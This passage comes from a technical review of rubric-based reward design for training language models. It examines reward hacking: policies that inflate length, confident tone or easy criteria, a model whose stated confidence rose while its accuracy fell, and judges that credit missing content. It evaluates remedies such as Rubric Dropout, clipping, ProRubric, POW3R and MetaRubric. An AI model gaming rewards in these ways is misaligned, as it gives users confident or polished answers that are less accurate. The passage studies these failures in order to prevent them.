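Biased labels can still distort a rubric's weights, as Isley and colleagues acknowledge. Their example is public service, which female applicants may be more likely to have done. Suppose an applicant pool has equal numbers of men and women, 60% of the women and 40% of the men have done public service, and public service deserves 1 point. If the labels add a point to every man's score and subtract one from every woman's, applicants with public service lose 0.2 points on average, and those without it gain 0.2. The fitted weight on public service therefore drops from 1 to 0.6, which lowers women's average score relative to men's even though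 gender isn't a criterion in the rubric.

Treating gender as a nuisance variable would correct the weights in this example. If the fit included gender, the weight on gender would absorb the 2-point difference, and public service would keep its weight of 1. The designers could then set the weight on gender to zero. Isley and colleagues leave gender out because a deployed admissions model probably couldn't legally include it. That obstacle seldom applies to length or formatting.

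### When a correction moves the problem

These results are encouraging, but removing one bias can lead the policy to exploit another. In the effort example, accuracy added 0.5 to the reward per unit of effort. Suppose length adds 0.8 and a confident tone adds 0.6. The policy first makes its answers longer. If the designers then set the weight on length to zero, the policy makes its answers sound more confident and still doesn't learn to make them more accurate.

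Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution and demonstrate it with a neural reward model. They trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, with a penalty for each token (a word or part of a word) in its responses. Raising the penalty shortened the average response from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Its confidence also became less predictive of whether an answer was right.

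Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the change. It probably did so because hedging takes extra words and reward models already tend to score confident answers higher. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, and sycophancy didn't change significantly, so a developer who checked only those would have considered the correction a success.

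They also re-examined a published correction that fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it. On a set of general instructions, the correction reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length across five neural reward models from 0.316 to 0.037. Those correlations pool responses to different prompts, whereas best-of-N selection compares responses to the same prompt. After the correction, the four strongest reward models favoured shorter responses within prompts, and in three of them this bias was larger than the original one.

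On school mathematics problems, all five favoured longer responses after the correction, and the same four did so more strongly than before. For general instructions, the length-adjusted win rate of the selected responses fell in two cases and rose in two others. In mathematics, the accuracy of the selected responses fell by 3.6 points in one case.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can rule this out. They construct four situations that differ only in the policy that training starts from. On the test data, the original reward, the corrected reward, and each response's true quality and measured features are identical in all four. The correction simply works in the first situation, works but increases a different bias in the second, increases another bias without improving quality in the third, and overcorrects in the fourth. The proof covers any reward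 that gives each response a single number, including a weighted rubric.

They propose comparing responses from two policies, one optimised for the original reward and one for the corrected reward. If true quality has gone up and no other unwanted feature has changed, the correction worked. They recommend doing this with best-of-N selection or a short training run, starting from at least two models of different origins, and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. They surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported information to pass this test. A correction that passes could still have increased a bias that nobody measured.

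### Remedies during training

The remaining methods act while the policy is learning. None of them works out what the intended weights should be.

| Method | Effect on wrong weights | Effect on judge error |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping random criteria | None on average | Makes mistaken credit less dependable |
| Clipping extreme scores | None | Limits how much one extreme score counts |
| Requiring criteria to hold together | Stops easy criteria from replacing a critical one within a group | None, and may increase it |
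| Shifting weight to criteria that separate the responses | Changes the weights temporarily, for faster learning | None, and may increase its influence |
| Shifting weight to criteria that the policy fails | Changes the weights temporarily, within limits | None without separate evidence checks |

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random share of the criteria from the reward at each training step. It scores all responses to a prompt with the same reduced rubric, so their rewards remain comparable. A policy that has found an easy way to satisfy one criterion, such as starting every answer with a tidy list, is then rewarded for it only some of the time.

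Write $\delta_k$ for how far a response's score on criterion $k$ is above the average for its group, so that its lead over the group is $u = \sum_k w_k\delta_k$. If each criterion drops out independently with probability $f$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde u] = (1-f)\,u, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[\tilde u] = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_k^2$$

The average lead shrinks by the same factor for every response, and GRPO's standardisation removes that factor, so a wrong weight still pushes the policy in the same direction. Only the noise changes, and it is greater when a lead comes from a single criterion. With $f = 0.5$, a response that leads by 5 points on one criterion has an average lead of 2.5 with a standard deviation of 2.5. A response that leads by 1 point on each of five criteria has the same average lead, but a standard deviation of only 1.1. Yang and colleagues suggest, as an intuition, that this noise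 slows the learning of tricks that depend on a single criterion. It would also affect accuracy if accuracy had a single large weight.

They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o mini as judge. A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the models' responses to prompts from other benchmarks. The table shows the stronger judge's average scores late in training.

| Model and subject | No dropout | About 30% | About 50% |
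|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout hardly changed each policy's best score, but it slowed the decline afterwards. In science, the 8B policy lost 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped, which is still a large loss. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than dropping none. With one run per setting, the smaller differences could be due to chance.

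Near-copies of a criterion weaken the effect of dropout. If three criteria cover the same thing and each drops out half the time, all three drop out together in only 12.5% of steps. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similarly worded criteria together, which further improved the stronger judge's scores at every model size. Designers would probably want to exempt a criterion such as "recommends a dangerous dose" from dropout.

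A judge's numerical scores can also be far more extreme on some criteria than on others, and clipping limits the effect. Fan and colleagues estimate a typical low score and a typical high score from the current group of responses, and move any score outside that range to its nearest end. If the typical scores are −10 and 12, a score of 40 for tidy formatting becomes 12, so formatting can't put one response more than 22 points ahead of another. They report that clipping ranked responses more accurately than the other ways of combining scores they tested, and that a policy trained with clipped scores got the best result on the WritingBench benchmark. But clipping can't correct a wrong score inside the range or a wrong weight, which still multiplies the clipped score.

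### Criteria that must hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the damage in its medical experiments to answers making up for missed critical criteria with points from easy ones. Its remedy, ProRubric, sorts a prompt's criteria into two to five groups, and an answer earns a group's combined weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group also specifies a failure, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's points.

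Grouping needs care, and the table applies two versions of it to the medical rubric with weights of 5, 3 and 2. The first puts accuracy and caveats in one group and leaves detail separate. The second makes accuracy a condition for earning any points.

| Answer | Weighted sum | Accuracy and caveats grouped | Accuracy needed for any points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate with caveats, little detail | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
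| Accurate and detailed, no caveats | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Accurate, nothing else | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Inaccurate, with caveats and detail | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

In the first version, a wrong but detailed answer scores higher than an accurate one without detail, because detail still earns points separately and a partly satisfied group earns none. The second version avoids this, but ProRubric doesn't allow it, since each criterion must belong to exactly one group.

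Grouping also changes how much each improvement raises the reward. Suppose the policy is accurate 60% of the time and includes caveats 30% of the time, independently. Raising accuracy to 70% adds 0.05 to the expected reward under the weighted sum but only 0.024 under the first grouping, because most of the newly accurate answers still lack caveats. Once 90% of answers have caveats, the same improvement adds 0.072 under the grouping. The grouping rewards gains in accuracy more than the sum does, but only after the policy has learned to include caveats, which is the easier criterion.

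*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that ProRubric made the incentives more sensible before any training. Naming an extra checklist item raised the reward by 2.2 points instead of 7.3, and recommending a risky and needless test lowered it by 5.8 points instead of raising it by 0.3. After training with ProRubric, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 36.8 for appropriateness, compared with 26.0 under the weighted sum, and its coverage was slightly higher. The untrained model had scored 54.1 for appropriateness, so ProRubric recovered about 38% of the loss.

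Points earned in one group can still make up for points missed in another, which may explain part of the remaining loss. Judge error may also explain some of it. The judge gives a single verdict on a whole group, and Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges often pass criteria with several parts when an answer meets only some of those parts.

### Shifting weight as the policy learns

Even correct weights can be inefficient for training. In *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) sampled groups of responses from two models and found that on roughly half of the criteria, every response in the group passed or every response failed. GRPO learns by comparing responses within a group, so it learns nothing from such criteria. The human-assigned weights were essentially unrelated to whether a criterion separated the responses.

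Their method, POW3R, keeps the human weights $w_k$ for evaluation but trains the policy with $w_k\alpha_k$. The factor $\alpha_k$ is larger when responses to the same prompt differ more on criterion $k$. If $g_k$ is the standard deviation of the criterion's verdicts and $\bar g$ is the weighted average for its category, such as completeness or style, the target for the factor is

$$\alpha_k = (1-\lambda) + \lambda\,\frac{g_k}{\bar g}$$

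The method keeps this factor within fixed bounds, updates it gradually, and gives every category the same total weight.

Suppose accuracy has a weight of 5 and caveats have a weight of 3 in the same category, and among 16 responses one is accurate and eight have caveats. The standard deviations of the two criteria's scores are 0.24 and 0.5. With $\lambda = 1$ and no bounds, the training weights become 3.6 for accuracy and 4.4 for caveats, which reverses their order. With $\lambda = 0.5$, they are 4.3 and 3.7. The human weights remain the official target, but the policy may spend a long time training on weights closer to the opposite priorities.

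In Tyagi and colleagues' own tests, which used three models on each of two datasets, POW3R scored higher in 24 of 30 comparisons and reached the same level in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) reports a smaller benefit from POW3R, about 0.9 points over ordinary GRPO.

Yang and colleagues got the opposite result when they tested POW3R on medical prompts from a different benchmark. Late in training, their stronger judge scored the policy trained with POW3R at 27.0 and the one trained with the ordinary reward at 28.2. The training judge also gave credit by mistake more often with POW3R. Tyagi co-wrote both papers, so the criticism comes partly from POW3R's own team. Plausibly, responses differ most on the criteria that the policy is just learning to game, and POW3R gives those criteria more weight. It was designed to speed up learning from a correct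 reward, and it can make a flawed one worse.

Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, instead shift weight towards criteria that the policy often fails. They pool similar criteria into groups and adjust each group's weight after every stage of training. If $\omega$ is the original weight and $L$ is the group's failure rate, then

$$w = \omega e^{\tau}, \qquad \tau \leftarrow \tau + \eta\,(L - \bar L)$$

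where $\bar L$ is the average failure rate and $\eta$ sets the speed. Limits on $\tau$ keep an optional criterion from overtaking a comparable essential one. In one illustration, the weight on using the evidence correctly goes from 6 to 5, while the penalty for overstating it goes from −6 to −8. The limits preserve the designers' order of priorities, but they also preserve any mistake in that order.

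MetaRubric deals with judge error separately. Fan and Yoon took 1,000 responses that a judge had credited for meeting a criterion and deleted the content the criterion required. GPT-4o mini still gave credit 82% of the time, and the newer GPT-5.4 mini did so 70% of the time. In training, they therefore ask the judge to score whether the response satisfies the criterion, whether it contains the required content, and whether the evidence supports it, and they use only the lowest of the three scores.

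With Qwen3-4B, the full method scored 13.0 for accuracy on difficult HealthBench conversations, compared with 10.6 for ordinary GRPO. Removing the evidence checks lowered the score by 1.2 points, and freezing both the weights and the wording of the criteria lowered it by 3.2. However, a variant of GRPO that changed only the training algorithm scored 13.3, and each result comes from a single run.

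Fan and Yoon also trained a new policy with the final adapted rubric from the start. It scored 9.0, barely above the untrained model's 8.8 and below the 10.6 from ordinary GRPO. Weights that help a policy at one stage can evidently be poor for training as a whole, so the adapted weights shouldn't replace the designers' own statement of what matters.
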